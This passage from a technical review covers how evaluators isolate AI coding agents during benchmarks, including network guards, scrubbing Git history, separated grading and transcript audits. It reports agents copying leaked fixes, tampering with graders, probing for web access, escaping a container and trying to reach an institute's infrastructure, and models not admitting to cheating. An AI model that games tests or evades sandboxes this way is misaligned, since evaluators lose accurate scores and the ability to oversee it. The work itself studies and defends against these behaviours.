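Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with Claude Code using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave the agent a long instruction to use the network only to install dependencies and reach services the task requires. Because an instruction works only if the model follows it, they also added two software controls. They disabled Claude Code's web search and page-fetching tools and installed a guard that examines every remaining tool request before it runs.

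The guard can make distinctions that a network allowlist can't. It lets the agent install an ordinary package by name but rejects a command that only downloads the package's archive or installs it from a web address. It also stops the agent from inspecting a second copy of the project under repair, wherever the copy is, while leaving separate libraries readable. These operations might all involve the same package index, in which case a firewall would have to permit all of them or none.

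This flexibility makes the isolation less certain. The guard's rules for web addresses list forbidden sites, including the large code hosts, question-and-answer sites and search engines, so any site not listed stays reachable. The guard also checks for explicit addresses in commands and in recognised kinds of Python code. But an agent's program can contact a site in ways that aren't obvious from its text, and then the written instruction is the only remaining safeguard.

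Chen and colleagues therefore call the arrangement closed-book rather than a fully offline sandbox. It is probably enough for comparing memory systems under identical rules, since an occasional lookup would add noise to the comparison without necessarily favouring one system. The absolute success rate of about 73% deserves more caution, because it is an estimate of unaided skill only to the extent that the guard and the instruction worked.

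### Searches that run on the provider's machines

The model service is the one host that an agent program inside the sandbox must always be able to reach, and providers also offer web search, code execution and file storage through it. When the provider runs a search, only the permitted connection to the model service passes through the sandbox's firewall. The agent could therefore have read the published fix even if the allowlist was strict and the log showed no refused requests.

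A domain list can't separate model inference, in which the model produces its next output, from the provider's web search, code execution and file storage. Houlamy and colleagues separate them in the relay, which by default forwards only inference requests. Blocking file storage prevents one run from leaving material there for another run that uses the same account. The operator of a trial can enable the provider's tools, but SplitBench's network policy does not cover their traffic.

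Such a relay has to check the contents of each request as well as its destination. With Anthropic's service, for example, a program turns on web search by including it in the list of tools sent with an ordinary inference request. The problem is smaller when the harness runs outside the sandbox, because the evaluator's software writes that list and the agent can't edit it. When the agent program runs inside the sandbox, the agent can get at the program's settings. Rodionov lists this as a remaining weakness of his ARC-AGI-3 harness. The agent might change its own configuration and turn web search back on, though he has not observed this.

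Rodionov's next study, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), had a simpler version of the problem. It tested Codex on ARC-AGI-3, on a set of mazes and on Terminal-Bench, a collection of practical command-line tasks. The agent's container could connect only to the domains that the model service needs, and Codex's web search setting was off. But that setting controlled only the built-in search tool. Codex also offered a search tool through Apps, a separate feature that was still on, and the results could come back through the permitted connection.

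Rodionov found this by auditing the logs. Agents had tried to use the tool in 15 of 8,424 task runs (0.18%). The runs were grouped into blocks, each a complete pass through a benchmark's tasks with one agent and one model setting. He discarded every block that contained an attempt, even if the search had failed. Based on the block sizes he gives, this removed 415 runs. He lacked the computing budget to replace them, so five of the 40 experimental conditions have two repetitions instead of three.

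Deleting only the 15 runs, instead of discarding whole blocks, could have biased the averages. An agent is presumably more likely to search when it is stuck, so the deleted runs would mostly have been on tasks it found hard, and the average of the remaining runs would have gone up. Rodionov gives a similar argument for repeating a whole block after a technical failure, because long, difficult runs are the most likely to have one.

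The restriction also covered only the agent's own container. The tasks ran in separate containers, and Rodionov notes that a task environment may have its own internet access and may make it available to the agent through the actions it provides. An evaluator who reports an allowlist should therefore state the network policy for each container, including those the agent controls only indirectly.

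After the audit, Rodionov switched off Apps. This closes the route he found, but a later version of Codex could add another, which the evaluator would have to discover before turning it off. A relay that forwards only inference requests containing no provider-run tools would probably have blocked the Apps search even if nobody had known the search existed.

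## Keeping solutions, repository history and tests away from the agent

Blocking the network stops an agent from downloading a project's corrected code, but the agent may already have that code in its task folder. Benchmarks in the SWE-bench family give the agent a copy of a real project's repository, which normally includes the project's version history, recorded by Git.

### Why a copied repository contains the fix

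SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from twelve Python projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, its builders collected pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and the bug reports behind them. They kept only pull requests that the project had accepted and that changed its tests. The solution to every task is therefore a later entry in the history of the repository that the agent receives.

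Git saves each state of a project as a commit, which records the files and points to the commit before it. Branches and tags are names for particular commits. A copy of a repository normally includes every commit reachable from its branches and tags when the copy is made. The benchmark builder then switches the working folder back to the commit before the fix, but this only replaces the visible files and deletes nothing from Git's store. In the Tutanota task, an agent could search the stored commits for the relevant error type and read the finished patch without network access.

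Deleting the later branches is not enough to remove the fix, because a tag for a later release may still lead to it. Git's reflog also records where each branch used to point, and Git keeps commits that no branch or tag leads to until a clean-up removes them.

### How the leak came to light

In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified noticed that agents could read later commits in the task images. The benchmark's maintainers already had code to remove these commits, but it missed some. They patched it and said that only fairly recent models seemed to have used the leaked commits, perhaps because their training had rewarded such shortcuts. Earlier agents had the same access but apparently didn't use it, which would explain why the leak went unnoticed for so long.

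*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that trains coding models, ran into the same leak in SWE-bench Pro. Over one weekend, the score of a model in training jumped by 20% to about 64%, enough to put it ahead of much larger models at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. In the transcripts, the agent searched all the stored commits, found the one with the fix and read it in full. Somebody had reported this leak a year earlier.

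The Poolside team also found the leak in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench. SWE-PolyBench's published images were clean, but an evaluator who built new images from its build code would reintroduce the leak. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder version, because its builders had removed the other branches but left tags that might lead to the fix.

Adams and colleagues removed all history outside the current branch from their own images. They also proposed fixes to the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Harbor, a framework that packages benchmarks for agents. In a separate experiment, they added an instruction to the prompt not to copy solutions from other branches, tags or logs. This reduced copying in early tests but did not end it.

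Fixing a benchmark does not help evaluators who keep using an old image. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers, or some 20 points, came from fixes it had copied from the commit history. The report dates from 2026, after the maintainers' patch, so the runs presumably used older images. Evaluators who publish a score should therefore name the exact version of the image as well as the benchmark.

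An image can also hold copies of the answer outside Git. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on several kinds of agent task, including writing a missing feature. Agents recovered the missing code from leftover build folders, spare copies of the source, package archives and caches. In one early training run, they did this in 12.33% of all attempts at the feature tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would therefore have underestimated the share of successes that depended on a leak. Zhang and colleagues then removed the leaks they had identified.

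### Sealing a repository

Lewis, whose study compared two configurations of one harness on the same tasks, prepared the SWE-bench Verified images so that neither configuration could find the fix. The preparation had three parts:

- A single artificial commit, containing the project just before the fix, replaced the whole history.
- Lewis deleted the remotes (the stored addresses of other copies of the repository), the tags, the reflogs and all commits that no name led to.
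- The preparation also masked other installed copies of the package under repair, caches, credentials, and stray files containing patches.

The third part deals with copies that dependencies and caches can leave in an image. Together, the steps cover the places where Zhang and colleagues' agents found their answers.

The tasks in FeatureBench, another benchmark in the study, are features that the builders have cut out of a project. The project's own tests for a feature would reveal how it should behave, so Lewis also removed those tests and their bytecode, the compiled form that Python saves next to a source file. Deleting only the source would have left a readable version of the tests behind. Inside the container, the agent could write only to the task folder.

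Replacing the history with one commit also removes information a real engineer would have. Old commits often explain why a strange line of code exists, and some projects derive their version number from Git tags at build time. Cursor also gives its agents a fresh repository with a single commit, but restores the original history at scoring time so the tests run as usual.

Some evaluators delete only the history that came after the task's starting point. Superconductor, a vendor of coding-agent tools, keeps the commits leading up to that point and deletes remotes, all other refs, reflog entries and unreachable commits. The agent can still look up when and why a line changed. This is closer to real work, but the evaluator has to check that each deletion succeeded, whereas a repository with a single commit needs little checking.

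Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, likewise removed commits made after the target pull request. A rule based on dates can miss the pull request's own commits, because developers write them before the project accepts the pull request. Superconductor's rule avoids this problem by following the links between commits.

The Qwen Team then reviewed how a model behaved in the cleaned environments. The model still searched the repository's history in 21.11% of attempts, but those attempts succeeded slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%). If the history had still contained the fix, they would probably have succeeded more often. Attempts in which the model obtained a solution by other means did succeed more often, at 72.3%. These are only correlations, and an agent may search the history more on harder tasks, but they suggest that the cleaning worked and that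 an agent that reads old commits isn't necessarily cheating.

Lewis did not seal the SWE-bench Pro images, which kept the upstream Git data they came with, although the solution files and the benchmark's task table stayed outside the container. Both harness configurations started from identical images, but the modified one took about three times as many steps on these tasks (25,750 against 8,357), so it had more chances to come across a fix in the history. It solved 72 of the 316 tasks, and the other configuration solved 31. If the images contained later commits, some of that difference could come from the leak. The main finding doesn't depend on this difference, since the sealed Verified tasks also showed a large gain.

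### Where the tests run

The benchmark's repository has to stay out of the sandbox too, because it holds the hidden tests and reference solutions. Most evaluators manage this while the agent is working. It is harder during grading, which usually involves running the agent's code, because that code can interfere with whatever runs beside it.

The simplest arrangement, used by Terminal-Bench 2.0, is to add the tests to the agent's container after the agent has stopped. The agent can't read the tests while it works, but it can change the container in which they will run. If it alters a program that the test setup relies on, the grader may report a pass for a task the agent didn't solve.

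Grading in a fresh container removes that problem. The SWE-bench harness applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there, so changes that the agent made elsewhere in its own container have no effect. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, also grades in a separate container. But the patch's code still runs alongside the tests, and Wang and colleagues showed that a patch can include a small file that makes SWE-bench's test program report every test as passing.

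Wang and colleagues found this with BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to earn a high score without doing the tasks. It reached nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. When a coding agent patched the flaws, the original exploits stopped working, but the auditor soon found others on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On four benchmarks that already had better separation, three rounds of patching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. They conclude that the design has to change so that the environment is no longer shared, because patches to the code cannot restore the missing boundary.

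Hardening the tests inside a separate container doesn't seem to be enough. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues moved the Terminal-Bench tests to a clean container and strengthened them repeatedly. An attacker that could read the grading code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

Harbor has since added the Rewardkit Worker, a tool that runs the submitted code under a restricted account in the grading container. This is a clear improvement, but the expected answers are in the same container, protected only by file permissions, and each benchmark author has to decide whether and how to use the tool. The remaining option is to keep the expected answers out of every environment that runs the agent's code.

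### How SplitBench divides the work

SplitBench, the framework by Houlamy and colleagues, separates running a task's tests from judging their results. In one of its tasks, taken from DeepSWE, the agent has to extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". In the original benchmark, the input and the expected answer are in the same test file, which runs together with the agent's code.

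In SplitBench, the agent works on the ABS interpreter in an agent environment. When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the files in the interpreter's repository with the originals and collects those that changed, except test files and leftover compiled files. Only these files, called the candidate, leave the agent environment.

SplitBench then copies the candidate into a fresh evaluation environment with no network access. There, a small program called the adapter runs the modified interpreter on the test inputs and returns the output. The adapter doesn't contain the expected answers. A trusted program called the Oracle holds them outside both environments and compares them with the returned values. Taking over the whole evaluation environment and reporting that every test passed has no effect, because the Oracle ignores such reports and checks for the expected answer, such as "ace".

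Each file that belongs to a task falls into one of three classes of visibility:

| Class | What it contains | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Instructions and working materials | Agent environment |
| Evaluation inputs | The adapter, setup scripts and other helper programs | Evaluation environment only |
| Hidden | Expected answers and unreleased test cases | Trusted side only |

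The candidate receives the current test inputs because it has to process them. It can't pass them on, because the agent has stopped by then and SplitBench destroys the environment after the test.

Each test, or group of tests that the benchmark runs together, gets its own copy of the evaluation environment. This prevents what could happen in one Terminal-Bench task, where the original grader ran two halves of a submission in the same environment and the first half could tamper with the second before it ran.

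The Oracle must also handle hostile output safely. SplitBench accepts only a single structured value of limited size and treats a crash or malformed reply as a failed test. It stores the returned values so anyone can recompute the verdict later.

This design has one large exception. Many DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands, which check that existing features still work. Converting each of these would have taken a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks accept the original test program's report for them. A candidate could forge that report to hide that it had broken an existing feature, though it would still have to return the right values for the new one.

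### Do the converted tasks measure the same thing?

A more secure grader helps little if it changes what the benchmark measures. Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. DeepSWE lost only one of its 113 tasks, but Terminal-Bench lost 21 of 89, so its converted version is a somewhat different selection of tasks. Fourteen of the 21 lost tasks don't fit the design, for instance because the result is a running service or because the task sets a speed target.

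AI agents did the conversions at a median cost of about $10 per task. One agent rewrote the grading and another reviewed it for faults. The reviewer objected to 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them, and in 67 cases it found at least one security problem. Almost no first draft was good enough, so the low cost is less reassuring than it seems.

To compare the graders, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt every task twice in the original setup and twice in SplitBench. Both graders then judged the same files from each attempt. The researchers left out five tasks because their original tests check things that a copy of the files does not preserve. On the other 175, the graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%.

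In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader wrongly counted crashed tests as passed. Another twelve arose because the agent had edited the project's tests or added broken ones. The original grader used these tests, while SplitBench replaced them. The last came from a program whose behaviour depended on timing.

The 98.7% leaves out 26 attempts that at least one grader did not grade. SplitBench rejected the files in seven of these because of an error in two conversions. Counting those seven as disagreements would lower the figure only to 98.2%. The numbers of tasks solved were also close. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 tasks in each of its two original runs, and 140 and 134 in SplitBench. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 in the original setup, and 118 and 125 in SplitBench.

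### What the attacks found

During conversion, the agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which is alarming. SplitBench accepted none, but this means less than it seems to, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected every attack written for it.

Their second experiment is better evidence. They told Claude Opus 5.5 to obtain a pass on each task without solving it. In one version, the attacker had a description of SplitBench's design. In the other, it also had the adapter and the Oracle's code, but never the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and the other 307 ended as follows:

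| Outcome | Attacker knew the design | Attacker also had the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| **Completed attempts** | **139** | **168** |

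Most of the successful attacks exploited tests that accept too much. One Terminal-Bench task requires the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, even among many other numbers. The attacker found weaknesses of this kind in 34 of the 180 tasks. SplitBench keeps each benchmark's tests unchanged, so their faults remain. The original graders also accepted 40 of these 47 passes and rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack.

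The reviewing agent missed both conversion errors. In a chess task, the attacker read the expected move in a comment in the Oracle's code. In another task, the agent has to set up a server, but the conversion never graded the server.

The faked implementations show a limit of judging by outputs alone. One task was to add a set of rolling statistics to a data library. The candidate returned correct values by calling another library that could already compute them, and the Oracle can't detect how the candidate computed a value. The original graders rejected all three fakes, but only because the attacker had written them for SplitBench's adapter.

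The zero in the table depends on what the researchers count as part of SplitBench. An evaluator who adopted the framework would care about all 64 false passes, whether they came from the framework, a conversion or an old test. The attacker also had instructions not to escape its container or attack the relay and the proxy, so the experiment doesn't test those parts. The attacker made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 307 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%.

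Even so, separating the grading seems to make a difference. Houlamy and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the original benchmarks, where safeguards interrupted 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected the files from 55 of those 71. The exact rates are unreliable because so many attempts were interrupted, but the observation that many attacks stop working once the grading is separate still holds.

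### Why a stronger sandbox would not have been enough

Houlamy and colleagues argue that a better sandbox alone could not have prevented the known attacks on grading, because those attacks use access that the benchmark itself grants. If the tests run where the agent has worked, the agent can influence them without breaking out of the sandbox. A microVM would not change this, because the agent's code and the tests would still be inside it together.

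The fault is in the isolation policy rather than the mechanism, as it is when a fix is left in the repository's history. SplitBench therefore changes the policy to limit which files are passed on for grading, what the candidate can access while it runs, and what the Oracle accepts as evidence.

Using more separate environments, which could be considered a form of sandboxing, would not by itself close every route by which agents can influence their own scores. Houlamy and colleagues point to BenchShield, a study of these routes, which found that running the grader in a separate environment closes most of them in four of the seven areas it examined. Routes remain whenever the grader has to run the agent's code, so SplitBench also moves the expected answers and the verdict elsewhere.

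A good policy is useless if the agent can break the mechanism that enforces it. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the host machine. SplitBench runs on Docker containers, and a similar exploit would defeat all its boundaries, including the one around the Oracle. Houlamy and colleagues therefore assume that the mechanism holds, and say that evaluators have to keep it patched or replace it with a stronger one.

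## Checking that the isolation held

SplitBench's boundaries hold only if its containers do, and every other sandbox depends on a similar assumption. An evaluator can test much of that assumption, but not by reading the configuration file, which lists only the requested settings. The software may ignore a setting, or the setting may cover fewer routes than its name suggests. For example, Rodionov switched off Codex's web search, but a second search tool stayed available.

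A results field that reports zero contamination is also weak evidence that the isolation held. Singh, who built *DreamBench-SWE*, stopped trusting that field after the leak in the benchmark's first run and checked the boundary directly. Evaluators can check it by testing the sandbox before the agent starts, monitoring the sandbox while the agent works, and reviewing the transcript afterwards.

### Before the run

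A preflight check tries out the sandbox's restrictions before the agent starts. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich and colleagues ran a suite of these checks once in every new sandbox, using three kinds of probe. For the Tutanota task, the probes might look like this:

| Probe | Example | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Try to open the folder of reference solutions, or a page on the public code host | The restriction is missing |
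| Adversarial | Try again from a nested shell or child process, or contact a numeric address instead of a name | The restriction covers only the usual route |
| Enablement | Call the model service, edit a file in the task folder, run the project's tests | The sandbox blocks work that the task requires |

The enablement probes, which check that permitted actions work, are easy to forget, but without them a sandbox in which nothing works would pass. All the probes should run under the agent's own account and through every tool the agent has. Hickey's checks missed an unsandboxed file tool because they tested only sandboxed processes.

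Davidovich and colleagues discard an attempt as an infrastructure error and start again in a fresh sandbox if a required probe fails or they can't put a restriction in place. This is called failing closed. Running the agent anyway and logging the problem would mix protected and unprotected runs in the same average.

Discarding an attempt at this stage doesn't bias the score, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. Davidovich and colleagues log each discarded attempt and repeat it until they have three valid runs per task, but they never repeat a run that has a score. The suite also deletes its own working files before the agent begins, so the agent can't use them to learn what the evaluator is protecting.

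Probes test only whether the sandbox enforces the policy that the evaluator wrote. The strictest policy in *Permission Denied* stops the agent from changing most files but lets it read them and connect to GitHub. That suits a study of how agents cope with company security controls, but if an evaluator copied the policy to stop agents from retrieving answers, the sandbox could pass every probe and still leave the answers accessible.

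A direct probe can also falsely suggest that the isolation held. If the evaluator mistypes the path to the reference solutions, they will seem absent from the sandbox even when the agent could open them. To avoid this problem, the evaluator can plant a canary, a harmless file with known contents, outside the permitted area. The evaluator confirms that the canary is readable from the host, then tries to read it from inside the sandbox.

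*DreamBench-SWE* has three such isolation tests, and all three passed. They showed that the agent's container did not expose the host's user directories, the benchmark's code, the hidden tests, the reference solutions or the task records. They also showed that neither the agent nor the second model, which processes memories between sessions, could read a planted canary, although both still worked normally.

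The tests did not cover the network, which the benchmark leaves open. Their results also apply only to the containers as they were when the tests ran, which is a good reason to repeat such checks in every sandbox, as Davidovich and colleagues do.

Enablement probes cover only basic operations, so it is worth checking that the whole task is still possible. Davidovich and colleagues replayed the reference solution of each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks under their strictest policy, and only 50 still worked. They found permitted solutions for another 32 tasks, in some cases after correcting a test that required a blocked location, and concluded that the remaining seven were impossible under the policy. Without this check, they would have attributed failures on those seven tasks to the agents.

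An impossible task can also provoke the behaviour that isolation is meant to prevent. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model kept looking for another way in, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Replaying the intended solution beforehand would probably have exposed the error.

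### While the agent works

A sandbox can log the actions it refuses. Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for 2,051 runs under their strictest policy, and 675 of these, about a third, contained at least one refusal. Network refusals were the most common, occurring in 500 runs and averaging 10.5 per affected run. The full experiment had 3,204 runs under that policy, so more than a third apparently lacked records complete enough to count.

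These logs show that the restrictions were active and often blocked agents' requests, but not whether any request got past them, because a successful request produces no refusal. To detect successful access, an evaluator can plant files and monitor them.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did this on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. They added a folder to the agent's environment with the task's real solution and tests, and a note on what the files were for. Software in the environment recorded any attempt to read or change these files. After the agent finished, the grading script collected the records, so nobody had to judge from the transcript whether the agent had opened a file.

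The researchers tested five models with five versions of the prompt in 2,225 runs. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. A vague warning not to exploit vulnerabilities reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the vague warning, and was still 16.3% when the prompt explicitly told it not to read the folder. An instruction that works for one model may therefore fail with another.

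Roth and colleagues describe their method as sound but not complete. Every alarm corresponds to a real access to a planted file, but the monitor would miss an agent that found the answer somewhere else or exploited a weakness in the original tests. The rates are therefore lower bounds on how often agents took any improper shortcut.

These rates may overstate how often agents benefited from a leak, because an agent that searches every file for a word could open the planted solution by accident and never use it. The environment was also designed to make the answer easy to find, so the rates show what these models tend to do with a leak, not how often an ordinary sandbox has one.

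To check that a sandbox is sealed, an evaluator would put the monitored file outside it, where any access means the barrier failed. The file should contain a unique, meaningless string instead of a real solution, so that the evaluator can recognize a leak if the string appears in a transcript or patch, and the leak doesn't give away an answer.

Network monitoring can reveal problems that planted files would not. UK AISI discovered one incident when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access for that evaluation, so a test for blocked connections would not have revealed the incident.

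### After the run

A reviewer can search the finished transcript for signs that the agent looked up an answer. People do this well but slowly, and a sample of a few transcripts can easily miss something that happens in one run in a hundred. Evaluators therefore often have a language model read every transcript and pass the suspicious ones to a person.

CAISI built a review tool of this kind and applied it to transcripts that it had originally collected for other purposes. People then checked every successful case that the tool reported:

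| Benchmark | What the agent did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found the secret string or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a later version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Satisfied the tests without a general fix | o4-mini: 5 |

Opus 4 also looked at some later commits in SWE-bench repositories, but never at the fix for its own task. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, for instance, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded. A review should record attempts and successes separately, because a failed attempt doesn't inflate the score but does show that the agent was looking for a way around the task.

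The first version of a reviewer tends to be either too strict or too lenient. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search, because people can dismiss false alarms but can't check cases the reviewer misses. It then used several models and read the transcripts they disagreed on to find unclear rules. False alarms became less frequent once the reviewers had the intended solution and clearer rules. Reviewers worked best with examples of what to flag and what to ignore.

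*DreamBench-SWE* shows how a simpler scanner can raise false alarms. It searched the results for markers associated with the hidden tests and reported several possible leaks. Singh checked the flagged files and found that the markers also appeared in material the agent was allowed to read. A stricter filter, which required evidence that the agent had read a hidden file, found no leaks. There is reasonable evidence for the stricter filter, but a filter designed after seeing the alarms should be tested on new transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses one set of transcripts to develop its scanners and another to compare them with human judgments.

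Missed cases are harder to count. UK AISI tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found, and it treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds. All five models it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks at least sometimes. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute also reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand, and knows of no successful cheating in those results.

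### The agent writes part of the record

The harness records tool calls and outputs, but the agent writes the commentary that explains them. This commentary can be candid. In one run by Roth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the planted tests and offered to redo the task without them. But UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

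A reviewer should therefore rely mainly on the recorded actions. Even these can be incomplete. If an agent runs a program that opens many files and prints only one line, the transcript shows that the program ran, but perhaps not what it read. Logs from a proxy or file monitor outside the agent's control can supply the missing information.

A reviewing model might also mistake part of the agent's transcript for an instruction. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends telling the reviewer explicitly that its job is to grade a transcript, and marking where the transcript begins and ends. The reviewer should also cite the messages behind its verdict so that a person can check them.

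Publishing transcripts also lets outsiders check the conditions of a trial. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had run it with access. The benchmark's documentation had not made clear which was intended.

### What to do with a violation

*GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 50 tasks that involve writing fast physics simulations for graphics processors. Its harness checks the file restrictions before each run. Afterwards, Claude Opus 5 audits the logs and code for network access, agents working in parallel, and computation hidden from the timer. Any violation counts as a failure, even if the program is correct and fast.

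The audit rejected one correct program, which lowered GLM-5.3's score from 88% to 86% of the 50 tasks. None of the other five systems lost a correct program. One of them, Claude Opus 5, passed all 50 tasks, but it was also the auditor, so its clean record would be more convincing if another model or a person had checked it.

CAISI suggests discarding affected runs when violations are rare and automatically scoring them as failures when violations are common. Discarding only the affected runs can inflate the average score, a risk that Rodionov reduced by dropping whole blocks. Roth and colleagues found that agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks, which suggests that the risk is real. Counting the affected runs as failures avoids this inflation, but a false alarm then turns a solved task into a failure. If the evaluator's own isolation failed and the agent broke no stated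 rule, repeating the task in a repaired sandbox is fairer.

### How much zero detections can rule out

If a reviewer examines 300 runs and finds no violations, the true rate could still be above zero, because violations may be rare or the reviewer may have missed some. A short calculation gives an upper bound on the rate.

Let p be the share of runs with a violation, s the share of violations that the detector catches, and n the number of runs. Each run then has a probability of p × s of producing a detection, and the probability of no detections in n independent runs is

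(1 − p × s)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For small rates, the expression is close to e^(−n × p × s), which equals 0.05 when n × p × s is about 3. The bound is therefore

p ≈ 3 / (n × s).

If a detector that catches 80% of violations finds none in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3 / (300 × 0.8), or 1.25%. At that rate, an evaluator would expect 3.75 violations and three detections, and would see no detections only about 5% of the time. If every violation turned a failure into a pass, violations at that rate would raise the score by 1.25 percentage points. That could reverse the order of two models whose scores are one point apart, but would hardly matter if they were 20 points apart.

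The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is often doubtful. Suppose the 300 runs are three attempts at each of 100 tasks. If a leak affects all three attempts at a task or none of them, and the detector catches all three or none, there are only 100 independent observations and the bound rises to 3.75%.

It also assumes that s is known. If a detector catches 40 of 50 known violations, the estimate of s is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 67% to 89%. Using 67% raises the bound for 300 independent runs to about 1.5%. The known violations may also be unusually easy to spot, since somebody has already found them. If the detector catches only 40% of all violations, the bound is 2.5%.

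The evaluator can estimate s better with monitored files, because the monitor records an access whether or not the reviewer notices it. The evaluator can give the reviewer transcripts of runs in which the monitor raised an alarm and count how many the reviewer flags. But the result applies only to that kind of violation. For a route that the reviewer can't detect at all, s is zero and the formula gives no bound, however many runs are reviewed.

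## How scores change when answers are put out of reach

Transcripts show how often agents looked up answers, but not how often they could have solved the same tasks without doing so. To estimate that, an evaluator can run the agents on the same tasks twice, once with access to the answers and once without, and compare the scores.

### Cursor's two harnesses

Cursor made this comparison on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. As Jain describes it, the standard harness allowed web access and used task images that still contained later commits. The strict harness gave the agent a repository with a single commit and a proxy that allowed access only to package registries. The table shows some of the results, in percent. "Max" and "xhigh" are the two highest settings for how much a model reasons.

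| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Strict | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.4 xhigh | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
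| Multilingual | GPT-5.5 xhigh | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Cursor tested 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting on Multilingual, and all of them scored lower in the strict harness. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last. Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress between those versions disappeared.

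Looking up answers probably can't explain most of the progress on these benchmarks, though. According to OpenAI, frontier models' scores on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That 57-point rise is far larger than any gap Cursor found.

The study is more credible because it reports an unflattering result for Composer, Cursor's own model. But Jain also recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench, and large score gaps on public benchmarks support that recommendation.

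### Why 55 points of look-ups cost only 14

If 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro were retrieved, as Cursor's auditing model judged, its passes in the standard harness divide into

retrieved: 0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 54.9 points

other: 87.1 − 54.9 ≈ 32.2 points.

Suppose that in the strict harness the agent again passed the "other" tasks and again failed those it had failed before. Then 73.0 − 32.2 = 40.8 points must have come from tasks on which it had previously looked up the fix. This means it passed 74% of those tasks in the strict harness.

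The true share could be lower if the agent now passed some tasks that it had failed with open access. Even if it passed all of those, which were worth 12.9 points, it would still have to earn 27.9 points from the tasks on which it had looked up the answer, which means passing just over half of them.

This calculation assumes that the 731 audited runs are representative of the runs behind the 87.1% score. It also relies on the auditor's verdicts, and Jain reports no comparison of them with human judgments. However, the main estimate isn't very sensitive to the auditor's accuracy. If only 50% of the successes had used a retrieved fix, the estimate would be 68% instead of 74%.

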